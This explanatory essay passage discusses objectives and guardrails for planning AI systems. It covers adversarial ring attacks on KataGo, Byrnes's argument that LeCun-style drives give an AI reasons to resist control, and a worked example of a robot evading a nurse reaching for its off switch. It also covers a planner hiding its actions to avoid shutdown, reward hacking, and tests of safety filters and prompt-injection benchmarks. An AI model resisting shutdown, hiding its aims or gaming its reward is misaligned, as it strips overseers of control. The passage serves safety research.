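One standard remedy is to train several world models and add a penalty wherever their predictions disagree. This works if the models make different mistakes, which they often do where training data are scarce. Tian and colleagues compared such a penalty with other changes on Wall. Unless stated otherwise, they used one search of 30 iterations and no replanning.

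| Change to CEM or DINO-WM | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best iteration | 56% |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Add the round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected labels | 82% |

The disagreement penalty helped, but models trained on the same faulty labels can give the same wrong answer. Fixing the labels worked best, although the engineers first had to discover that the labels were wrong. The model's error on held-out data was normal, so it did not reveal the fault.

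The round-trip check is Tian and colleagues' own remedy. A small network receives two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions that would lead from the first to the second. If the plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states correspond to a small one, the planner penalises the mismatch. The network estimates only the total because many sequences of five actions connect the same two states. The check adds at most 3.1 per cent to planning time and leaves the world model unchanged. It raised success in all seven combinations with a high adversarial rate, and the increase was statistically significant in five of them. With MPPI on another world model, JEPA-WM, success on Wall rose from 56 to 94 per cent.

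The check brought no significant gain where the adversarial rate was already low, and on Push-T with JEPA-WM success fell from 67 to 52 per cent. It would also miss the child hidden behind the linen trolley. If the world model leaves the child out but predicts the robot's own movement correctly, the actions still match the predicted states, so the plan passes the check.

Frequent replanning corrects many mistakes. In 600 navigation episodes, Yin and colleagues counted 179 failures after the standard planner's first plan and 33 after its third. Replanning helped less on pushing tasks. With one of the models, failures on Push-T fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150. Lee and colleagues' planner took a new observation after every block of actions but still stalled, because the scene had not changed and it applied the same faulty ranking. Replanning also cannot undo a collision, a safety limit that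 success rates do not capture.

A shorter horizon gives prediction errors fewer steps to build up, but the planner then relies on the critic for everything that happens later, and the critic can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues tested the milder change of weighting all predicted frames equally in the cost. Their planner normally puts 51 per cent of the weight on the last frame and about 3 per cent on the first. With equal weights, success on unfamiliar mazes rose from 57 to 72 per cent. On a pushing task with an unfamiliar square block, it fell from 23 to 21 per cent, and the stalls remained.

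Retraining the model on the planner's own choices addresses the problem more directly, because ordinary training data contain few of the odd actions that a planner chooses. Lee and colleagues ran their planner on separate episodes, recorded what happened, including stalls, and retrained part of the model on the results. Success in pushing a T-shaped block rose from 53 to 68 per cent. When they also gave the planner a memory of its prediction errors in the current episode, success reached 79 per cent. But in the mazes, retraining lowered success from 79 to 73 per cent on the standard layout and from 57 to 49 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

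AdaJEPA, an earlier system that keeps adjusting the model's weights during the task, did even better on the T-shaped block, at 85 per cent. But if a hospital tested a robot's world model before approving it, and the robot worked this way, it would be running a slightly different model by the end of each errand.

### How simple opponents beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, has none of the robot's trouble with predicting what an action does. It knows the rules exactly, and its objective of winning is equally clear. The fallible parts are a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search that relies on both outputs. Engineers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of times the search passes through the tree before each move. KataGo plays better than any human from about 64 visits, by the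 estimate of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

By the end of 2022, researchers had trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, while KataGo's network fails to detect the danger. The opponent won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. It is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

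More search did not reliably solve the problem. When a branch of the search tree stops before the capture, the network evaluates the final position, and it evaluates positions with these rings incorrectly. Extra visits help if they extend the search far enough to find the capture.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences by training new opponents against each:

- KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training games. The original attack stopped working, but a retrained opponent won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.
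- Nine rounds of alternating training between attacker and defender produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers. The final attacker, which took about a quarter of the defender's computing power to train, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.
- A program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new opponent won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine-round experiment at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar pattern for KataGo's December 2023 network, where the attacker's win rate fell from 65 to 27 per cent as search increased sixteenfold. The researchers could easily defend against a known attack, but not against the next one. They also found a new weakness, unrelated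 to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

A hospital corridor is easier than Go in one respect, because no opponent is looking for the robot's weaknesses. But on Wall, the planner found the faults without any attacker, just by searching for plans with low predicted cost. The Go results also suggest that a clear objective and more search won't make up for errors in a learned critic.

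Later work has improved the networks but has not shown whether the weakness is gone. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the usual kind, which mainly pick up local patterns. On 24 games from the original attack, their measure of the attack's success fell from 70 to 24 per cent. They did not train a new opponent against the improved network, which is the test earlier defences had failed. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a similar network misjudging positions that involve a rare type of capture, perhaps because its training games contained too few examples.

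Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, later beat KataGo in an official game in July 2026 (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He started with a two-stone advantage, so the result reflects KataGo's playing strength and has little bearing on its blind spots.

According to KataGo's update log, the project's main training run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Their greater strength is only weak evidence that they are safe from ring attacks, because the 2022 version lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat, even though it was far stronger than those amateurs. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also vulnerable, so the new networks need the same test, with new opponents trained against them.

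## Writing the objective that the system pursues

KataGo's objective was easy to write because the rules of Go define who has won. No such rules exist for a hospital robot or for a system that could help with most human tasks, so engineers have to write those objectives themselves. The more general system's objective would have to cover far more than carrying trays through corridors. In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost is the permanent part of the objective.

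### What LeCun puts into the intrinsic cost

In the 2022 paper, LeCun describes the intrinsic cost as a measure of the agent's discomfort, which the system computes for its present state or for a predicted one. The ingredients he suggests include:

- pain and danger, such as too much force on a joint, extreme heat or holding a dangerous tool
- energy, where a low battery or heavy power use raises the cost
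- basic skills, such as standing up if the robot has legs
- curiosity, where new situations and actions with visible effects lower the cost, so that the agent gathers varied data for its world model
- social drives, where company, praise and other people's joy lower the cost and their pain raises it

The cost of a state is a weighted sum of these fixed terms, plus the critic's estimate of what comes later:

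$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\mathrm{TC}(s)$$

Each ICᵢ is one hard-wired term, uᵢ is its weight and TC is the critic.

LeCun makes the terms immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" and a drift toward bad behaviour. A system that could rewrite its own cost function could easily minimise it by changing the formula to return zero for everything.

The weights are less secure because the configurator can change them from task to task. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, an early analysis of the paper, notes that LeCun does not specify how the configurator would learn to adjust the safety terms. In the corridor example, driving straight on added 6 points plus 50 for brushing past the man, while waiting added 12. If the configurator cut the guardrail's weight to a tenth, driving on would add 11, less than waiting, and the robot would brush past the man even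 though the immutable term had not changed. Engineers could fix the guardrail weights too, but then the configurator could not relax the half-metre rule when the robot has to hand a patient the tray.

The critic extends the fixed terms beyond the end of the plan. The short-term memory holds past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them, and training adjusts the critic to reduce

$$\left(\mathrm{IC}(s_{t+\delta})-\mathrm{TC}(s_t)\right)^2$$

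which is the squared difference between its estimate at time t and the cost recorded a time δ later. If the robot has several times set off for the far wing on 30 per cent charge and run low ten minutes later, the critic learns to penalise the start of such trips, when the battery is still fine. LeCun compares the fixed terms to pain and the critic's forecasts to fear. Since the critic learns from recorded costs, its estimate for a kind of harm that has never occurred is a guess.

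### Submission and empathy

In an August 2025 speech, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even once it was smarter than them (reported by Rogelberg, 2025, in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea (reported by midian182 in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). He would hard-wire a system's architecture so that it can act only to complete the objectives people set, and only within its guardrails. The two guardrails he put first were submission to humans and empathy.

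LeCun also wanted many simpler rules. One of his examples, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, is that a robot should not swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can write that rule as a formula over the arm's speed, the distance to the nearest person and what the gripper is holding, and they know how to build a detector for each.

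They have no such recipe for submission or empathy. A formula for submission would have to specify whom the robot obeys when a nurse and a patient give it opposite orders, and what counts as obeying an order that it could satisfy in several ways. A formula for empathy would have to measure what someone feels. LeCun argues from biology that such drives can be hard-wired. Evolution hard-wired parents to care for their young, and as a side effect people and many other animals also protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is a fair point in favour of hard-wired drives, but it also means that such a drive can attach to things it did not evolve for, which is a problem for an engineer who needs to know in advance what it will attach to.

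### Why ordinary drives give reasons to resist control

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, has raised this problem for several years. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that a highly capable AI with the intrinsic cost LeCun sketches would probably be indifferent to people's welfare and try to escape their control.

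He begins with the drives in LeCun's list. If an AI has a hunger term tied to its battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to do so, or by getting access to a charger that nobody else controls. A pain term gives it a reason to prevent people from hurting it, and a curiosity term gives it a reason to secure a supply of new experiences without asking permission. These are cases of instrumental convergence. Almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, because these help it achieve the goal.

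The hospital robot doesn't need a hunger or pain term to resist being switched off. Suppose it is six metres from the patient's door, its planner looks ten steps ahead, and a nurse is reaching for the off switch. At each step, the task term adds one point per metre still to go, and the planner looks for the lowest total. If the robot lets the nurse switch it off, it stays at six metres for ten steps, and the total is 60. If it first spends two steps getting round her, the total is 18. If it drives straight on and brushes past her, it gets 6 points plus 50 for breaking the guardrail. That total of 56 is still lower than the total for being switched off. The calculation assumes that the world model predicts what the switch does and that the cost function keeps counting while the robot is off. An engineer could change either of these or raise the penalty, but only after noticing the problem.

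One reply is to delete hunger, pain and curiosity from the list of drives. Byrnes answers that an AI may need curiosity to learn anything, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell produce the same incentives. Another reply is that people have these drives and still make good colleagues, so we should simply treat AI systems well. Byrnes answers that most people also have kindness and a respect for norms, and that someone who lacks those may cooperate only while it benefits them.

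LeCun has long rejected this line of argument. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. That is a good answer to the claim that an intelligent machine will want power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because the robot in the example has no urge to dominate and still gets a lower total by keeping the nurse away from the switch.

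### A score for kindness

The social drives are supposed to outweigh these incentives, but LeCun's paper gives them only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore had to guess how an engineer would build them, and he says so. His version goes like this:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves around.
2. Pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are joyful, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain.
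3. Combine the ratings into one score, with a negative weight on pain.
4. Train a network to predict the score from any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost, where a high score lowers the cost.

If all five questions have equal weight, the robot on an ordinary ward might get 6 for interaction, 5 for joy, 9 for company and 2 for praise, minus 4 for pain, for a total of 18. In Byrnes's example, an AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until, in their delirium, they thank it over and over. That AI would get 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 for pain, for a total of 39. The network's ratings are accurate, since those people do look happy, but the five questions leave out everything else that matters about how they are living.

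Byrnes notes that a high score for some outcome does not prove that the AI would pursue it, since people know that heroin would feel good and mostly don't seek it out. He still thinks that a failure of this general kind is likely, and that nobody has given a strong reason to expect otherwise.

The network's errors add to the problem with the questions. It learned from frames of ordinary scenes and has to score scenes unlike any of them. The critic also has to generalise, because it predicts the network's scores for futures that have never happened. The planner searches for low totals, so it tends to find plans that the network or the critic scores wrongly. If the network's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the critic's have one of 4, and the two are independent, their combined error has a standard deviation of 5. Among 10,000 equally good plans, the planner would then pick one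 that looks about 19 points better than it is.

When the critic overrates a plan and the robot carries it out, the recorded cost is higher than predicted, and training can correct the critic. Freezing the network that computes the score protects it from tampering, but also means that its errors are never corrected. Byrnes imagines an AI that finds films of happy people pleasing to watch, starts editing its own, and discovers that certain odd textures raise the score. From then on, the critic would accurately predict high scores for such films.

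An engineer could add a penalty for straying far from familiar situations. The idea has some support, since a similar limit helped the planner on Wall, and it suits a robot that carries trays. But Byrnes worries about systems built to have new ideas. He expects that the penalty would suppress much of what the developers wanted from such a system, and that they would eventually lower it.

### A fixed formula over changing numbers

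A reader of Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the latent state as input, not camera images. Byrnes replied that this might make the network's task somewhat easier but would make labelling harder, since people can rate a video frame but not a list of unlabelled numbers. He also asked how the cost could stay permanently fixed, as it is supposed to, while the encoder that produces those numbers keeps learning.

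Suppose a robot's latent state has two numbers, the first tracking the distance to the nearest person and the second tracking the battery charge, and the guardrail adds a penalty whenever the first number is low. After further training, the two numbers have swapped roles. The world model has adjusted to the swap and predicts as well as before, so the training loss does not reveal it. But the guardrail still penalizes low values of the first number, which now tracks the battery charge. The robot can therefore drive into people without penalty when its battery is full, and it avoids even an empty corridor when its battery is low.

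The training methods described earlier do not rule this out, because even at their best they do not determine which axes the encoder uses. A working encoder would more likely drift gradually than swap two axes suddenly, so engineers could catch the change if they keep testing for it.

Developers can deal with the problem in a few ways, each with a drawback. They can freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did before training their robot's predictor, but the robot then can't learn to recognise a new kind of wheelchair. They can retrain the guardrail after every encoder update, but the guardrail is then no longer immutable and somebody has to check each new version. Or they can connect the guardrail to a separate frozen detector that works on the camera image, which is practical for detecting "a person is within half a metre" but much less so for "this person is distressed". Another commenter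 on the post suggested slowing the whole system down, so that the upper levels of the world model change little over any five-year period and people have time to keep up, though companies seem unlikely to agree to this.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it rewards, but the agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported that they had trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one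 only during training.

The training software computed the CoinRun agent's reward for getting the coin. The trained agent was a network that turned images into moves, and it had no formula for that reward when it played. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards on every training level, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

An explicit cost removes this part of the problem. LeCun's planner would compute the coin term while playing and apply it to every predicted state, so if the coin moved, the lowest-cost plan would lead to its new position. This is an advantage over a trained policy, as long as perception can find the coin there.

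The critic can reintroduce the error. If the planner looks ten steps ahead and the coin is 40 steps to the left, no plan reaches it, and the coin term is the same for every plan. The choice then depends on the critic's cost estimates. If the critic learned on levels where moving right always brought the coin closer, it assigns lower costs to states further right, and the agent runs the wrong way even though its objective is correct. Engineers can avoid this when they can measure progress, for example by penalising the distance to the coin. They have no such measure for a goal like a patient's recovery, where the system depends on the critic for most of the way. LeCun's reactive mode, in which a network imitates the planner's past choices, has the full CoinRun problem.

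Byrnes describes another route in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could, among other things, found and run a company.) In most systems of this kind, he writes, a part of the reward that has never been triggered does not affect the AI's current goals. An AI that understands its own code may therefore delete that part before it would have mattered. LeCun's design does better within the length of a plan, because the planner applies every fixed term to the predicted states, whether or not that term has ever been triggered. Beyond the end of the plan, the critic has no record of a term that has never been triggered, so the problem remains.

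### Iteration, modest systems and the human example

LeCun expects engineers to work out objectives as they do other engineering problems. He has said that making AI safe will be "a process of iterative refinement", as it was for cars and aircraft, and that mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity (collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*). In Seoul in October 2026, he added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and take control (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

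Iteration has worked well with AI that plans or learns from rewards. Byrnes retells the case of a graduate student who evolved a program to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an endless board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed, and it won by default. A programmer can patch a trick like that and run the training again. Byrnes accepts that this works, because the program can't affect anything outside the game and the programmer can always change the program afterwards.

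He objects that a good enough planner would predict the patch. If it expects people to switch it off when they see what it is doing, then hiding its actions is part of a good plan. Even if earlier and clumsier systems give themselves away, he thinks engineers would know only how to block each bad action, not how to give the system better aims. The prediction that a system will hide its aims is more speculative than the point about blocking bad actions one by one, which describes how engineers already work.

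Simple drives may be enough for a limited system. A tray robot whose world model represents only distances, batteries and obstacles can't plan around a nurse's intentions. But a better robot would need to predict what people will do to avoid them. A world model good enough to predict that the nurse will step aside may also predict that she will reach for the switch, and nothing in the design shows when simple drives stop being enough.

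The human example is the best reason to think the problem has a solution. Byrnes believes that the brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and search, and that its innate drives still produce compassion in most people. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his picture of a mostly hard-wired steering system that sets the goals for a learning system. But those drives evolved through selection among an enormous number of brains. Byrnes, drawing on an earlier estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, puts the computation at roughly a quadrillion times what it would take to train GPT-5. AI developers can't repeat that process, so they would have to understand the drives well enough to write them down.

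### From the era of experience to reward function design

David Silver, who led AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a more flexible objective in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". The agents they described would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. If a user asked to get fitter, a network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward, and the user's feedback would keep adjusting that network. Silver and Sutton argued that such a reward can be corrected when people show concern, before a badly chosen goal does much damage.

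LeCun's proposal keeps the objective fixed so that the system can't corrupt it, but this also makes the objective hard to correct. Silver and Sutton's proposal makes correction easy, but the agent's reward then depends on what the user says, which a capable agent can influence. In the July 2026 questions and answers, Byrnes includes both proposals among those whose objectives would have terrible consequences if an AI pursued them ruthlessly. He tests a friendly-sounding reward, such as a supervisor pressing an "approve" button, by asking what would maximise the presses. An AI could get more presses by being helpful, but also by threatening the supervisor's children.

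In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He illustrated why choosing the reward is hard with the example of punishing an AI for lying. The penalty can only follow a lie that someone or something detects, so in practice this sensible-sounding rule is the same as the foolish-sounding rule of punishing the AI for getting caught lying.

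Byrnes and LeCun also disagree about language models. LeCun calls them intrinsically unsafe and offers planning as the remedy. Byrnes thinks that today's language models get most of their behaviour from imitating people, and that this makes them less ruthless than a system that searches for the best-scoring plan. He names AMI Labs among the groups building AGI in the most dangerous way. He thinks the reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models probably makes them more ruthless too, but that it plays only a small part in determining their output.

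His own attempt at a better objective starts from two human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward, which he explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, makes it pleasant when someone paying attention to you seems to feel good. Over time it grows into pride and a wish to live up to one's own standards. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026), he considers what would happen if engineers copied both drives into an AI. Sympathy alone could lead back to the heroin drips, so he relies on Approval Reward to make the AI respect what people want for themselves. He also worries about whom the sympathy would cover, since an AI might care about people as little as most of us care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

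Byrnes went back and forth longest on whether great power would remove one of an AI's motives for honesty. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he writes, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable AI might find plans for which getting caught is almost inconceivable, and then imagining it would not deter the AI. But he notes that people also take pride in their principles when nobody is watching, and can even care how a fictional character would judge them. LeCun's "submission to humans" faces the same difficulty, because it has to hold even when the system could disobey without anyone finding out.

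## Limits that a plan may not break

LeCun wants guardrails to hold whatever the task. If a guardrail is just one term in the sum that the planner minimizes, a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it. Engineers can avoid this by making the guardrail a constraint, a condition that a plan must meet before the planner considers the other terms.

Suppose a shortcut would lower the hospital robot's other penalties by 10 units, but the world model predicts a 2 per cent chance of a collision. With a collision penalty of 400, the expected collision penalty is 0.02 × 400 = 8. That is less than the 10-unit reduction, so the planner takes the shortcut. A constraint that limits the chance of a collision to 0.1 per cent would rule out the shortcut, however large the reduction.

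No single penalty has the same effect as a limit on collision risk, because the robot weighs the penalty against what a plan saves. Raising the penalty to 600 would stop the robot this time, but it would still take the shortcut if doing so saved 20 units. A penalty of 10,000 would rule out any plan that takes more than a 0.1 per cent risk to save 10 units. It would also make the robot reject a plan that takes a 0.05 per cent risk to save 4 units, which the constraint permits.

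The penalty and the constraint both depend on the model's prediction of risk. If the model wrongly puts the risk of the shortcut at 0.05 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and the plan also meets the constraint, so neither guardrail stops it. A planner that compares thousands of plans tends to find ones whose risk the model has underestimated.

With a constraint, unlike a penalty, engineers must also decide what the robot does when no plan meets the limit and what period the limit covers. The period matters because a robot that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of collision at every step has a 9.5 per cent chance of colliding within 100 steps, if the risks are independent.

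LeCun's 2022 formula adds its fixed terms together, so they act as penalties. He later told TIME that a system "by construction" cannot violate its guardrails, which makes sense only if the guardrails are constraints.

### Four ways to enforce a limit

A constrained decision process puts the limit into the optimisation itself. It looks for the policy π (the rule for choosing actions) with the lowest expected task cost, among those that keep some other expected total below a limit d:

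$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here c is the task cost, and g could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities are right and the optimiser finds a true solution, the average number of collisions per errand stays below d. But this limits only the average. If d is one in a thousand, the policy could have no risk of collision on 99 errands out of 100 and a 10 per cent risk on the other.

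A shield gives a stronger guarantee. Engineers start with a finite model of the world and delete every unsafe state. They then delete any state in which every action might lead to a deleted one, and repeat this step until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form a set W. At run time, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results lie in W, and otherwise substitutes an action that passes this test. A system that starts in W never reaches an unsafe state if the model includes everything that can happen and the sensors identify the current state correctly. A suitable finite model is hard to find. Ten objects with 100 possible positions each give 10²⁰ states, and if the model allows a person to step anywhere at any moment, W may be empty.

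Control barrier functions avoid the list of states. An engineer writes a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and requires that it never fall too fast:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

Let h be the robot's distance from a man standing in the corridor, minus half a metre. In each step, h may fall by at most a fraction α of its current value, so if it starts at or above zero, it stays there, and the robot never comes within half a metre of the man. Suppose α is 0.25 and the robot is 2.5 metres away. Then h is 2, so the robot may advance by at most 0.5 metres in this step and, if it moves that far, 0.375 metres in the next. If the planner proposes a two-metre move, the filter substitutes the closest move that satisfies this limit.

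The guarantee assumes accurate measurements, a correct model of the motion and, at every safe state, at least one available action that satisfies the inequality. The last condition often fails if h measures only distance. A robot that travels at two metres per second and brakes at one metre per second squared needs two metres to stop, so h must also subtract the stopping distance. If the man walks towards the robot faster than it can back away, no available action satisfies the inequality.

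A backup controller is a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set out the standard construction. A state is recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure and ends somewhere it can stay safe for good. Writing 𝒞 for the set of recoverable states, f for the dynamics, u for the planner's proposal and π_b for the backup, the filter executes

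$$a=\begin{cases}u & \text{if } f(x,u)\in\mathcal C\\ \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This works because a robot in a recoverable state always has a backup manoeuvre available, and after it carries out one step, it can still carry out the rest. The proof requires deterministic dynamics, a backup that depends only on the current state, and a final state that is safe. Stopping is safe in an empty corridor but not in a doorway that people need for an evacuation.

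### When the unsafe set is learned

Nobody can write h for soup slopping over the edge of a bowl, though anyone can recognise the spill in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore trained a classifier on latent states, using images labelled safe or failed. Its output ℓ(z) is negative when the latent state z shows a failure. A second network estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it does its best from now on:

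$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

where ẑ′ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state. A negative V means that the robot is bound to fail. Before each action, the filter computes V for the predicted result and switches to a learned safety policy if the value is too low. In a simulated task of lifting a block from between two others, the classifier recognised a failure only at step 28, when the neighbouring blocks had fallen. V had turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

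The same task allowed a direct comparison of penalties with limits, over 50 trials each:

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Constrained decision process, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Constrained decision process, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The researchers tried several penalty weights before choosing one. The filter did best, but it still let the arm knock over a block in one trial out of five, so it was far from a limit that a plan may not break.

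A real robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A policy trained on bad examples spilled in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong. The training data also had to include spills (150 recorded demonstrations), and collecting failures this way would be unacceptable with patients.

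Unfamiliar states cause a stranger problem. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car whose world model had never seen it enter a certain forbidden area. When the model imagined the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere, so the filter saw no danger. Their remedy counts ignorance as a failure. A score u measures the disagreement among several predictors, and the filter replaces ℓ(z) with

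$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon-u)\}$$

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The result turns negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε, so the robot avoids situations that its model does not understand. They report that this kept a real arm away from failures, including while a person played Jenga with it by remote control.

The method sets ε from data on familiar situations, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. This limits how often the filter classifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it makes the harmful error of classifying an unfamiliar situation as familiar.

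*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that adapts during use. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. This should help with the stiff M&M's bags, but not with the child behind the linen trolley if the encoder leaves the child out of both states.

### A filter that could not see the block

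Mootz and colleagues tested that last situation in November 2026, using a JEPA from a paper LeCun co-wrote. A planner steers a ball through a simulated maze, where a block in the way appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. A small classifier scores each proposed action for danger, and if the score is too high, the ball brakes instead.

They set the threshold by conformal calibration, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how good the classifier is. The threshold is the eleventh-lowest score among 598 dangerous actions not used in training. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as those 598, it has at most a 2 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

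The researchers compared three inputs for the classifier: the planner's latent state, one from a version of the world model that they had also trained to predict danger, and one from a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

| Input to the filter | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block let through | Goals reached |
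|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent state trained for both jobs | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of the goals it could get to, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with 7 per cent with the separate encoder.

All three filters let through about 2 per cent of dangerous actions overall, as the theorem guarantees. But the filter on the planner's latent state let through 15 per cent of the dangers that the block caused. Its overall rate stayed near 2 per cent because most dangers came from the walls, and the filter caught nearly all of those. A hospital that saw only the overall figure would not know that the filter missed far more of the dangers from one kind of obstacle.

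The bound also applies only to random actions, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on those. A planner's search favours actions that the networks misjudge, and they leave extending the bound to planned actions for future work. They tested one maze and one world model, so the gap between encoders may differ in size in other systems.

### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Language models that operate computers raise the same question, and engineers have more experience with them than with tray-carrying robots. The usual guardrail checks each proposed action and blocks it if it looks harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that blocking an action does not help a car already heading for an obstacle. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, on the outcomes of simulated drives to predict whether an action will make failure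 unavoidable and to propose a safer action.

When ReGuard chose every action itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of drives and failed in 18.8 per cent. GPT-4o, without special training, succeeded in 31.7 per cent, while a controller that knew the true state of the road succeeded in 85.2 per cent. In a shopping test, where the agent had to keep a basket under 50 dollars, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded seven times out of eight. ReGuard was overconfident, recognising only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery would fail. Pandya and colleagues also needed a simulator that reliably reports harm, and few office tasks have one.

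*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model as the world model. The model describes in words an action's immediate effects and possible later consequences, and lists any written safety rules the outcome would break. For example, upgrading the computer's main copy of Python may get one program running but later break system services that rely on the old version. If the action's risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent has to revise the action and its plan.

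In tests, a GPT-4o agent's compliance with the safety rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent on the OS-Harm benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages. The agent also finished more of its tasks. With smaller predictors, compliance on OS-Harm was 92 to 94 per cent.

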